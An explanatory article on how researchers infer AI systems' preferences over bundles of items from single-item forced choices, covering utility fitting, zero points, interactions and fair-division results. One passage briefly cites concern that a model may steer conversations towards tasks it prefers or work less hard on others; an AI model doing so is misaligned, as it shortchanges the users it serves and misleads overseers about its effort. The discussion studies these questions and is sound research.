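# Inferring AI systems' preferences over bundles from their reports on single items

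## What does it mean to prefer one combination of items to another?

Preference elicitation means finding out how an agent ranks the things it could have, either by asking it or by observing its choices. Economists and computer scientists have studied it for decades, mostly for use in auctions, and in recent years researchers have asked large language models the same kinds of questions. Most of those questions concern single items, such as one task or one outcome. But tools, tasks and outcomes tend to come several at a time, and the value of a combination does not always follow from the values of its items. Estimating it from those values takes little effort, but the result is correct only under some conditions.

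An *item* is one thing, task or outcome that a system can have or lack. A *bundle* is a set of items that a system has together, and the empty bundle contains no items. A *valuation* is a function v that gives every bundle a number, so that a system prefers bundle A to bundle B exactly when v(A) is larger than v(B). In *Ultra valuations*, Lehmann (2017) allows any such function, so values may be negative, a large bundle may be worth less than a small one, and the empty bundle may have a value other than zero.

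Auction theorists usually assume more. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) set the value of the empty bundle at zero and assume "free disposal", which means that an extra item never makes a bundle worse because the owner can throw it away. This is reasonable for shirts but less safe for tasks, which a system cannot throw away once it has to do them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 language models choose between a shorter and a longer run of the same task, then made them perform their choice. The models usually chose the shorter run more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. The wider definition, which does not assume free disposal, is therefore the better place to start for AI systems.

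### An example with four items

Suppose an AI system could receive any combination of four items. Item a, a larger context window (the amount of text the system can process at once), is worth 5 to it. Item b, a persistent notes file, is worth 4, item c, a code interpreter, is worth 3, and item d, a dataset, is worth 1. Having nothing is worth 0. The context window and the notes file do the same job, so having both is worth 2 less than the sum of their separate values. The interpreter and the dataset are each more useful with the other, so having both is worth 6 more than the sum of their separate values. There are no other interactions between the items.

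| Bundle | Sum of single-item values | Interaction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 5 | – | 5 |
| {b} | 4 | – | 4 |
| {c} | 3 | – | 3 |
| {d} | 1 | – | 1 |
| {a,b} | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| {a,c} | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| {a,d} | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {b,c} | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| {b,d} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {c,d} | 4 | +6 | 10 |

Adding up the single-item values gives 9 for {a,b} and 4 for {c,d}, but the true values of these pairs are 7 and 10. Addition therefore ranks {c,d} last among the six pairs when it is actually the most preferred.

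The *marginal value* of an item is how much it adds to a bundle already held. In symbols, the marginal value of x given W is

v(x | W) = v(W ∪ {x}) − v(W).

The notes file adds 4 for a system that has nothing, but only 2 for a system that already has the larger context window (7 − 5 = 2). The dataset adds 1 on its own, but 7 for a system that already has the interpreter (10 − 3 = 7). A *single-item report*, meaning a rating, ranking or comparison of items taken one at a time, covers only what each item adds for a system that has nothing.

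*Complements* are items worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* are items worth less. Lehmann and colleagues illustrate both from the bidder's side. A diner might offer $40 for a fine steak dish together with a bottle of Chateau Lafitte but only $10 for either alone; a shopper might offer $10 for a blue shirt, $10 for a red one, and still $10 for both. Lehmann turns the idea into a signed quantity, the complementarity of x and y given a bundle A already held:

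c_A(x, y) = v({x,y} | A) − v(x | A) − v(y | A).

It is +20 for the dinner and −10 for the shirts. In the four-item example, with nothing held beforehand, it is −2 for a and b, +6 for c and d, and 0 for every other pair.

The subscript A matters because whether two items are complements or substitutes depends partly on what else the owner has. Lehmann's example of shoes shows this. Suppose that only complete pairs have any value. To someone with no shoes, two left shoes do not interact, because they are worth nothing separately or together. If that person already has one right shoe, the two left shoes are substitutes, because either one completes the pair and the other is then useless.

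In an *additive valuation*, every bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. Every complementarity is then zero, an item adds the same amount whatever the system already holds, and the reversal in the table cannot happen. But the four single-item values would be 5, 4, 3 and 1 with or without the interactions, so nobody could tell from them alone whether their sums give the correct bundle values.

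### Rankings and numbers

This arithmetic works only if the 5 and the 4 measure amounts, and often they do not. An *ordinal* report is a ranking, such as a before b, b before c, and c before d. A *cardinal* report consists of numbers whose differences are meaningful, so we can say, for example, that the step from d to c is twice as large as the step from c to b.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Utility Engineering* that a set of consistent ordinal preferences determines a utility function (a number for each outcome, larger for better ones) only up to monotonic transformation. Any other numbers that keep the same order represent the preferences equally well. This is a serious limitation for bundles, because "worth more than the sum" has no meaning without amounts to add. In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) give the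 example of a bidder who values two items together at 8, the first alone at 4 and the second alone at 3. The items are complements, since 8 is more than 7, and the bidder ranks the pair first, then the first item, then the second, then nothing. If the pair were worth 6 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the items would be substitutes, since 6 is less than 7.

In auctions, cardinal numbers come from money, since a bid is an amount. For a language model, they can come from a *random utility model*, which explains how often a system picks one option over another in terms of hidden scores plus noise. They can also come from lotteries. Suppose a system is indifferent between getting the notes file for certain and an 80 per cent chance of getting the larger context window, with nothing otherwise. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 5 for the context window, the notes file is then worth 4.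 This holds only if the system values a lottery at the average value of its possible outcomes, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a property to test in each model.

### Why anyone settles for single items

Each of n items is either in a bundle or out of it, so there are 2^n − 1 bundles, not counting the empty one. Four items form 15 bundles, ten form 1,023, and twenty form 1,048,575, but twenty items have only 20 single values. The gap is wider if a researcher can ask for comparisons but not for amounts, because twenty items form 190 pairs while their bundles form about 550 billion.

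Human bidders report values for only a small fraction of the possible bundles. Hudson and Sandholm explain that valuing even one bundle can be computationally hard, there are too many bundles, sending all the bids is burdensome, and bidders may not want to reveal so much. But Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* that a procedure that lets people report on bundles can allocate goods far more efficiently than one restricted to single items. They cap the number of bundles the auctioneer may ask each bidder about, and give 100 as an example.

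A language model can be asked more questions than a bidder, and could reasonably be asked a million. At one question a second, that would take about twelve days. But every further item doubles the number of bundles, so thirty items form more than a billion, and questions need repeating if the answers vary. Mazeika and colleagues worked with 500 outcomes, which form a number of bundles that is 151 digits long. Even the 124,750 pairs were enough that the researchers chose adaptively which ones to ask about.

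Single-item questions cost very little by comparison. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer, drawn from a pool of 200. Each model saw 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. The whole study, with 20 models and several experiments, cost around $800 in computing.

### Three things a set can mean

Writers on preference use the word "set", and the notation {a,b}, for very different situations. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), distinguishes three of them. The agent may get all the items together, chance may pick one, or the agent may choose one. A later work, *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results* (2021), uses "conjunctive" for having the items together and "disjunctive" for a set of alternatives, only one of which comes about.

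In the four-item example, the ranking of {a,b} and {c,d} depends on what a bundle means. If a bundle is a fair coin toss between its items, {a,b} (the context window and the notes file) is worth 4.5 on average, and {c,d} (the interpreter and the dataset) is worth 2. If the system chooses one item from the bundle, {a,b} is worth 5 and {c,d} is worth 3. If the system has both items at once, {c,d} is worth more, at 10 to 7. Items can interact only on this last reading, because on the other two the system never has both.

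Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, make the same comparison without numbers. How an agent that prefers x to y should rank {x} against {x,y} depends on what it will receive from the set. If one object is picked at random, {x} is better because it guarantees x. If the agent picks one object, it can be indifferent, because it will take x either way. If it receives every object in the set, it may well prefer {x,y}, because it gets y as well as x.

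That "may well" depends on a further condition, which Barberà and colleagues illustrate with candidates for a committee. Suppose again that x is better than y. If both are welcome, having both is better than having x alone. If x is welcome and y is unwelcome, x alone is better than both together, and both together are better than y alone. If both are unwelcome, having both is the worst outcome. The ranking of x over y is the same in all three cases, but the *zero point* differs. The zero point is the value of having nothing, and items count as good or bad relative to it.

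Under free choice, an agent may value a larger menu for the freedom it offers, or as insurance in case its preferences change or an option disappears. Barberà and colleagues therefore allow {x,y} to rank above {x} here too, for reasons unrelated to owning both.

Results proved for one reading can fail on another. Much of the theory deals with chance, where a basic principle called dominance says that adding an object worse than everything in a set makes the set worse. Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that for six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both dominance and a second mild-looking principle, that adding the same new object to two sets should not reverse their order. But dominance is the wrong principle for items had together, so this result does not prevent us from inferring preferences over such bundles from preferences over single items. For example,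 the dataset is the least valuable of the four items, yet adding it to {a,b} raises the value from 7 to 8.

How to interpret a language model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt. A *forced choice* makes the system pick one of two options, so it presents the items as alternatives. A question about a bundle must state that the system would have all the items at the same time, or the system may answer a different question.

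### Where the question arises for AI systems

The question arises when researchers measure AI systems' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models forced choices between outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Wang and colleagues did something similar with tasks, and they give several reasons to care about the results: a model may steer conversations towards tasks it prefers or work less hard on the others, its preferences may clash with those of its users, and preferences may bear on claims about AI welfare and on the prospects for trade between humans and AI systems. Few of these situations involve one item at a time; an agent at work, for example, gets a queue of tasks and a set of tools.

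Preferences over bundles also matter when deciding what to offer a system or assign to it. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* lists model preferences and practical, low-cost interventions among the topics the company wants to study, while stating deep uncertainty about whether its models' welfare matters morally. Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on the model's task preferences and on how it trades welfare interventions off against the values it acquired in training. A developer who could grant several such interventions at once would be choosing a bundle, and might easily include two that do the same job.

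A model may also prefer one outcome to another without doing better work to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this directly with seven models. Each model wrote pairs of texts, such as essays and grant abstracts, under prompts that differed only in the outcome promised for success. Judges who could not see the promise then compared the two texts. If preferences worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have been better. According to the paper's title, preferences did not work this way.

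"Preference" here means a pattern in an AI system's answers and choices, and doesn't require the system to feel anything. Wang and colleagues define it as a disposition to choose one thing over another, to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. The pattern can change with the instructions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, once in its default role as a helpful assistant and again under prompts that gave it other characters. The utilities of an "evil" character correlated at −0.146 with those of the assistant. A valuation thus describes a model in a particular role, so a researcher who asks about single items under one prompt and about bundles under another may be comparing two different valuations.

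## How are a language model's answers about single items turned into numbers?

Researchers usually get the numbers from forced choices. They write each item as a short text, show the model pairs of items, count how often it picks each one, and fit scores to the counts. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 outcomes, and several later studies have used the same procedure.

The researchers gave the model two descriptions, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. In the four-item example, option A might be "You receive a larger context window" and option B "You receive a persistent notes file".

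A model may favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Suppose a system picks the context window nine times out of ten when it is option A, but only six times out of ten when it is option B. Pooling gives 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. But a system that always answered "A" would score 50 per cent on every pair, as would an indifferent one, so it helps to look at the two orders separately too. The researchers also pooled answers over several wordings, because a preference that appears under only one wording may have little to do with the items.

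Counting answers is simple when there are few enough pairs to ask about them all. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the researchers asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, or 102,960 questions in all. If the model picked x in seven of the ten answers, they put the probability that it prefers x at 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues had too many pairs for this, so they used the answers they already had to choose the next pairs likely to be most informative. For example, once a system has picked a over b and b over d nearly every time, asking about a and d is unlikely to add much. This method gave more accurate results than asking the same number of questions about randomly chosen pairs.

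### From counts to scores

The last step is to fit a random utility model to the counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose the version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each item as varying from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², and it assumes that the system picks whichever item has the higher value at that moment. The difference between two independent bell curves is also a bell curve, so the probability of choosing x over y is

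P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The mean is then the item's score, and the variance shows how unsettled the system's valuation of it is.

The Bradley–Terry model is simpler. It gives each item a single score s and assumes a slightly different shape of noise:

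P(x over y) = exp(s(x)) / (exp(s(x)) + exp(s(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

Suppose the scores of a, b, c and d are 5, 4, 3 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the system will pick a over b in 73 per cent of answers and a over c in 88 per cent. Thurstone's model, with a variance of 1 for every item, predicts 76 and 92 per cent.

How far apart two items' scores are depends on how consistently the system picks one over the other. If it picks a over b 73 per cent of the time, their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 1, and if it picks a 88 per cent of the time, they differ by 2. But if it picks a every time, any sufficiently large difference fits the answers equally well. A system whose choices never varied on any pair would therefore give us a perfect ranking of the items but wouldn't show how strongly it prefers one to another.

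### What a good fit shows

To check the scores, researchers fit them to some of the pairs and test how well they predict the answers to the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* held back 5 per cent of the pairs for this test, or between 459 and 701 in each group of outcomes. It also checked that the scores made sense, for example that saving more members of a species scored higher than saving fewer. Mazeika and colleagues found that accuracy on the held-back pairs rose steadily with model size.

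High accuracy is good evidence that a system's answers are consistent with one another. One score per item is then enough to predict choices that were not used in the fitting, which would not happen if the system answered at random. However, Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it named the option that the system picked more often, so accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The held-out pairs are also pairs of single items, so even perfect accuracy is no evidence about whether {c,d} is worth the sum of c and d.

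Anyone who adds scores must also choose which scale to add them on. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that weighs language models' errors by how much harm they would do, uses the exponential of each Bradley–Terry score, so that equal differences in score become equal ratios between weights. This suits its purpose, because those ratios are the odds of choosing one option over another. Both scales predict the same choices between single items, but they can rank bundles differently. For the four items, the exponentials are about 148, 55, 20 and 3, so b and c together come to 75, far below a. On the original scale they come to 7, which is more than a's 5.

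### The missing zero

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted choice between items. If the scores 5, 4, 3 and 1 become 7, 6, 5 and 3, Bradley–Terry still predicts that the system will pick a over b 73 per cent of the time.

Adding the same constant to every item's score can change which bundle has the higher total. With the original scores, a (5) beats c plus d (4), but after adding 2 to every item, c plus d (8) beats a (7). The constant counts once for a and twice for c plus d, so adding t gives totals of 5 + t and 4 + 2t, and the order reverses when t is greater than 1.

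Bundles of equal size don't have this problem, because adding the same number to every item raises their sums equally. The sums for {b,c} and {a,d} are 7 and 6, and adding 2 to every item makes them 11 and 10. So if the items don't interact, a developer who will grant exactly two of the four can compare sums without knowing where zero is. The developer does need to know where zero is when deciding whether to grant one item or two.

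Multiplying every score by the same positive number is harmless, since it multiplies every sum by that number too.

Fitted scores have a zero point, but its position is usually arbitrary. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses scores shifted so that their average is zero. In the four-item example, this means subtracting 3.25, which leaves 1.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. Reading this zero as "worth nothing" would imply that the system would rather not have the interpreter or the dataset, although it wants both. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, so the dataset would score 0 and appear worthless. Both conventions are acceptable as long as nobody adds the scores.

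Questions about lotteries show how large the differences between outcomes are relative to each other, but they don't automatically fix a zero either, because we can still add a constant to every value without changing the predicted answers. A lottery between the context window and nothing does fix the zero, because "nothing" is one of its outcomes.

### Ways of fixing it

The most direct method is to include an opt-out. The researcher adds "You receive nothing" to the list of items, fits a score for it along with the others, and subtracts that score from all of them. In the four-item example with centred scores, "nothing" would score −3.25, and subtracting it would bring back 5, 4, 3 and 1. This works well for tools but is harder for tasks, because the alternative to a task might be another task, a pause or the end of the conversation, and each of these could have a different value for the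 system. The researcher therefore has to specify the alternative in the prompt.

A rating scale can supply a zero if one of its points means "neither good nor bad". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models how happy a conversation had made them, on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 meaning neither. If a model answers 4, we could treat that conversation as worth zero. Williams (2026) quotes this scale in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's review of evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models.

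We would still need the steps on the scale to be equal before adding ratings. Suppose 4 is neutral, and a system rates two items 5 and a third item 6. The first two together match the third only if the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The Happier Lives Institute likewise treats neutrality and linearity as separate questions in its work on human well-being surveys.

Values can also be expressed in money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) values flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms in dollars, although the language model there judges what a person would want, not what it wants itself. The method assumes that a dollar counts the same whichever item is bought, so an item worth U at price p has a net value of U − p. This fixes the size of the unit but not the zero, because adding $100 to the value of every flight would leave the difference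 between any two flights at given prices unchanged. To find the zero, the researcher has to include the option of buying nothing, for instance by finding the highest price at which the system would still buy the flight instead of staying at home. A language model usually has no money of its own, so for its own preferences such a price would be hypothetical.

A correct zero is still not enough to justify addition. *Better than Nothing*, on what makes a life good or bad, gives the example of the Celsius scale. Its zero is clearly defined as the freezing point of water, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether the well-being of different people can be added, and argues that we would first need a natural way of joining the things we measure that behaves like addition. Weight has one, since two stones weighed together weigh the sum of their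 separate weights. The natural way of joining two items is to have both, but the context window and the notes file together have a value of 7, not the sum of 9, even with the correct zero.

### The zero point of Ren and colleagues

Mazeika and colleagues asked about hypothetical states of the world, while Ren and colleagues wanted to measure experiences a model had gone through. According to Williams, Ren and colleagues put two conversation transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. The transcripts covered more than 300 kinds of conversation, and with images and audio clips included, the study covered 56 models. The researchers fitted Thurstone scores to the answers, then located a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones.

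The Center for AI Safety's website for the study lists 18 kinds of conversation with their scores. Positive personal reflection has the highest, at +2.30, and coding has +0.70. Tedious tasks have −0.33, conversations with a user in crisis −1.34, and attempts to make the model break its rules −1.63. Eight of the 18 are above zero. If the zero point were 0.4 lower, 13 would be above it, but no predicted choice between two conversations would change. The website also ranks models by the share of their experiences that are not confidently negative, which depends on where the zero point is.

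How we can use such a zero depends on how researchers found it. Using a neutral rating or an opt-out requires no assumption about how experiences combine. Researchers can also find a zero by comparing bundles of different sizes, because the unknown constant counts once per item, but this calculation needs a rule for combining the items.

The four-item example shows what happens if that rule is addition. Suppose we know the centred scores and can learn from the system's choices how much better one bundle is than another. The system values {a,c} at 3 more than a alone. If values add, c must be worth 3, so the constant to add back to its centred score of −0.25 is 3.25, which is correct. But the system values {c,d} at 7 more than c alone, which would make d worth 7 and the constant 9.25. Comparing {a,b} with a would give a constant of 1.25. Each error equals the interaction between the two items,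 which is +6 for c and d and −2 for a and b.

Ren and colleagues asked models to compare bundles, and Williams takes the results to suggest that the models' preferences have meaningful amounts and not just an order. To the extent that a zero point depends on adding up the items in such bundles, it assumes additivity and so isn't independent evidence for it. A more cautious way to use bundles is to ask only whether adding an experience makes a bundle better or worse. This assumes that an experience that is good on its own is also good when combined with others, but not that the amounts add up. This method would give the right sign for all four items in the example.

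Ren and colleagues also gave models something close to a real opt-out, a function that ended the conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with lower scores, though this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. This is better evidence of a link between low scores and avoidance than a verbal report would be. It does not establish exactly where zero is, because a model may have reasons to continue a conversation it dislikes. The ratings do not establish this either. Their correlation with the scores from paired choices averaged 0.47 across 42 models, so their neutral point could easily correspond to a score other than zero.

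### Preferences, judgements and role-play

Williams doubts that these numbers measure "functional valence", meaning states that function like pleasure and displeasure in a system, whether or not it is conscious. He accepts that the models' answers are coherent and reflect something inside the models. In twelve models, Ren and colleagues could predict the choices from internal activity with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for the scores fitted to the choices themselves. But he argues that we would expect the same results if the models had only preferences, or judgements about value. A person can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling anything at the time.

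Role-play is another possible explanation. A question about which conversation made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, and Williams suggests that this may lead it to answer as a character who can. He also cites Anthropic research that found the same internal representations of emotions active for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. The model might therefore be tracking how the assistant character would feel, as it does for other characters. He points out that a model could also have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both why it uses the end-of-conversation function to leave such conversations and why it reports being sad about them.

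*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of measuring such states and proposes three tests. Different measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model trained to have a different level of welfare should still differ from the original when both are given the same conversation history. Ren and colleagues' results partly satisfy the first two. But a model that played one character consistently enough could probably pass all three, so the tests do not fully answer Williams.

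His objection matters little if the scores are used to predict which item a system will choose, because the researchers fitted them to choices. It also doesn't rule out using the scores to decide which tools to offer, since a system can prefer a tool without having any feeling about it. But if the system was playing a role when it answered, the predictions apply only to that role.

The objection matters much more for claims about welfare, including any attempt to add up good and bad experiences. For example, the low score for conversations with a user in crisis (−1.34) may reflect a judgement that the user's situation is bad. A model could make that judgement and still prefer to have the conversation because it could help. In that case, the score would be the wrong number to add to a bundle of tasks, and a developer who kept such users away to protect the model would be acting against its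 preferences.

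## What does a ranking of single items say about bundles?

Adding up scores requires a reliable scale and, when the bundles differ in size, a zero point. A ranking of the items requires neither, and it is sometimes enough to compare two bundles. If a system prefers a to b and c to d, we might reasonably conclude that it prefers {a,c} to {b,d}, however strong or weak each preference is.

This conclusion is correct if the system has *responsive preferences*, an assumption that Alvin Roth introduced in 1985 in his work on college admissions, where colleges rank applicants one by one but admit them in groups. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) gives an exact definition. For any bundle S and any two items x and y outside it,

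S ∪ {x} is at least as good as S ∪ {y} exactly when x is at least as good as y.

Under this definition, replacing an item with a better-ranked one always improves the bundle, and adding an item never makes it worse. *Swap Bounded Envy* (2025) likewise considers only "goods", not "bads", and describes additivity as a stronger version of the same property. For unwelcome tasks, we could still compare bundles of equal size in this way, but an extra task would make a bundle worse.

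### The matching test

Repeating such replacements gives a simple test. Bundle S beats a different bundle T if we can pair each item of T with its own item of S that the system ranks at least as high. For example, if the system ranks a over b over c over d, then {a,c} beats {b,d}, because replacing b with a and then d with c improves the bundle each time.

The quickest way to apply the test is to go down the ranking and count how many of the items so far are in each bundle. S passes if its count is never lower than T's. If the ranking is a, b, c, d, then {a,d} is ahead of {b,c} by one to zero after the first item but behind by one to two after the third. Neither bundle passes, so the ranking doesn't settle which is preferred. If the items are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1, {a,d} totals 6 and {b,c} totals 7. If a is worth 10 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but {a,d} totals 11 and {b,c} still totals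 7.

No other test could draw more conclusions from the ranking. Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, in *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences*, state that a bundle passes exactly when it has the larger total under every set of positive values that fits the ranking. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, prove a version that allows ties between items. This is because if S fails the test, then at some point in the ranking T has more of the items down to that point than S does. If we give every item down to that point a value close to 1 and the rest values close to 0, T has the larger total.

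For four items, the test settles 14 of the 15 comparisons between two-item bundles. It settles 110 of the 120 comparisons between bundles of any size, including the empty bundle. Nine of the ten unsettled comparisons are between bundles of different sizes, such as {a} and {b,c}. The test can never rank a bundle without a above a bundle with a, because a might be worth more than all the other items together.

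### When the test gives the wrong answer

All of this assumes responsive preferences, which the system in the example does not have. The matching test ranks {a,b} above {c,d} because a and b are the two best items, but {a,b} is worth 7 and {c,d} is worth 10. Of the 14 comparisons between pairs that the test settles, seven are correct, six are reversed, and one ranks a pair above another of equal worth.

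Five of the six reversals involve {c,d}, whose items are complements. The sixth involves the substitutes, a and b. The system prefers b to c, but if it already has a, it would rather add c, because {a,c} is worth 8 and {a,b} only 7. A smaller interaction would not reverse the preference. If having both the context window and the notes file reduced their combined value by only 0.5, {a,b} would be worth 8.5, still more than {a,c}. Responsive preferences therefore allow some interaction, as long as it never outweighs the difference in value between two items being swapped. We cannot tell from the ranking of single items whether this condition holds.

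### How much stays open with more items

Even without interactions, a ranking settles a smaller share of the comparisons between bundles as the number of items grows. For n items, the matching test settles C(2n+1, n) − 2^n comparisons, where C(2n+1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n+1. That is 92 per cent of all comparisons for four items, 67 per cent for ten and 49 per cent for twenty. For 500 items, the number of outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, it is about 10 per cent.

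In *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, Maclagan counted how many complete orderings of the bundles fit one strict ranking of the items, for up to seven items. She counted the orderings that some set of additive values can produce, and also those that satisfy a weaker condition called independence, under which adding the same items to two bundles never reverses their order.

| Items | Comparisons settled by the matching test | Additive orderings | Orderings that satisfy independence |
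|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 of 28 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 110 of 120 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 430 of 496 | 516 | 546 |
| 6 | 1,652 of 2,016 | 124,187 | 169,444 |
| 7 | 6,307 of 8,128 | 214,580,603 | 560,043,206 |

With three items, the only open comparison is whether a is worth more than b and c together, so there are two possible orderings. With four items, the answers to some comparisons restrict the answers to others. For example, if a is worth more than b and c together, then {a,d} must beat {b,c}. The ten open comparisons therefore give only 14 additive orderings, not 2^10.

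To count the additive orderings, Maclagan treated each list of item values as a point in space. Each comparison between two bundles divides the space in two, according to which bundle has the larger total, and each resulting region corresponds to one ordering. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of items. When a researcher knows only how a system ranks seven items, more than 214 million orderings of the bundles are still possible, even if a bundle's value is known to be the sum of its items' values.

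When there are at least five items, an ordering of bundles can satisfy independence without fitting any additive values. With five items, this is true of 30 of the 546 orderings that satisfy independence. With seven items, it is true of 62 per cent of the orderings that do.

Responsiveness is weaker still, because it only restricts comparisons in which one bundle is the other with an item replaced or added. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* points out that the order of bundles of different sizes can otherwise be arbitrary. A system with responsive preferences could prefer {a} to {b,c} and yet prefer {b,c,d} to {a,d}, even though the only change is adding d to both bundles. With four items, 78 strict orderings are responsive, compared with 14 that are additive.

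The difference matters in practice when agents divide goods. Suppose an agent splits the goods as evenly as it can into one pile per agent. Its "maximin share" is the value it places on the worst pile, and a weaker guarantee uses more piles. *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* (2021) shows that when valuations are responsive but not additive, no meaningful guarantee of this kind is possible, even for two agents.

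### Necessary and possible preference

Researchers in fair division, who study how to divide goods among several agents, often work with rankings alone. Bouveret and colleagues note that asking agents to put a number on every possible bundle may be unrealistic. Aziz and colleagues add that when no money changes hands, agents may find it easier to manipulate a procedure in which they report how much they value the goods.

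Their solution is to track what the ranking leaves open. A system *necessarily* prefers S to T if S is better under every ordering of the bundles that fits its ranking of the items, and *possibly* prefers S if S is better under at least one. The assumptions determine which orderings count, and here only responsive orderings do. The system then necessarily prefers {a,c} to {b,d}, but it possibly prefers {a,d} to {b,c} and possibly prefers {b,c} to {a,d}.

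Bouveret and colleagues give an example with two agents. The first ranks the items a, b, c, d, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. If the first agent gets {a,d} and the second gets {b,c}, the rankings don't determine whether either envies the other. If the first gets {a,b} and the second gets {c,d}, neither will envy the other, however much more they value one item than the next. Often, no division of all the items can rule out envy. For example, if both agents rank the same item first, whoever does not get it might value it more than all the other items together.

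The word "necessarily" is justified only if the assumption behind it holds. Suppose the first agent is the system in the four-item example. It gets {a,b}, which it values at 7, and the other agent gets {c,d}, which the system values at 10. The system therefore envies the other agent, even though the division was supposed to rule out envy.

When preferences are responsive, the same idea can help a developer with just one system. *Assigning a Small Agreeable Set of Indivisible Items to Multiple Players* (2016) calls a set "necessarily agreeable" if, under every responsive preference that fits the agent's ranking, the set is at least as good as the remaining items together. *Computing an Approximately Optimal Agreeable Set of Items* (2017) gives a condition on the ranking that guarantees this, and the matching test also leads to one: at every point in the ranking, the set must contain at least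 half of the items so far. For example, a developer who can grant five of ten tools could choose the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth. The system would not prefer the other five, and the developer would not need to know how much it values each tool.

Possible preference is much less useful as a guarantee. *Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) calls possible fairness a weak criterion, because users whose actual values are different may consider the result unfair. For a single system, the same objection applies to any choice between {a,d} and {b,c}, because we could justify either bundle by choosing values that fit the ranking. It would be better to say that the ranking is insufficient and ask the system to compare the two bundles directly.

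### Completing the order by assumption

Researchers who need a complete order of bundles can add an assumption about how much each item is worth, for example by giving each position in the ranking a fixed score. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, {a,d} and {b,c} tie at 5. With scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1, {a,d} wins by 9 to 6. The researcher chooses the scores, so the result of this comparison reflects that choice and not the system's answers.

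The second set of scores produces a *lexicographic* order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. We compare the best items of the two bundles first. If they are the same, we compare the second-best items, and so on until we find a difference. If one bundle runs out first, the larger one ranks higher, provided the items are welcome. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) uses a rule of this type, the leximax extension, to get a complete preference that depends only on the ranking.

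The rule is responsive and even additive, since we can represent it by giving each item a value larger than the combined value of all the items ranked below it. But this is a very strong claim about the amounts, because it implies that the system would rather have the context window alone than the other three items together. In the four-item example, the context window is worth 5, while the other three are together worth 8 without the interaction between the interpreter and the dataset, and 14 with it.

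We can check the lexicographic rule on the ten comparisons that the matching test leaves open. Suppose the four items had values of 5, 4, 3 and 1, with no interactions. The rule would get two of the ten comparisons right, reverse four, and rank one bundle above the other in four that are actually ties. The rule is a sensible assumption for a system with one overriding priority, but the ranking provides no evidence that a system has such a priority.

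### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

A lexicographic order ranks all bundles of any number of items. This is consistent with Kannai and Peleg's theorem that, with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both dominance and independence, because the lexicographic order does not satisfy dominance.

Under the principle, adding an object that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Under *independence*, in the form Kannai and Peleg used, if set A is better than set B, adding the same new object to both may make them equal but must not make B better than A.

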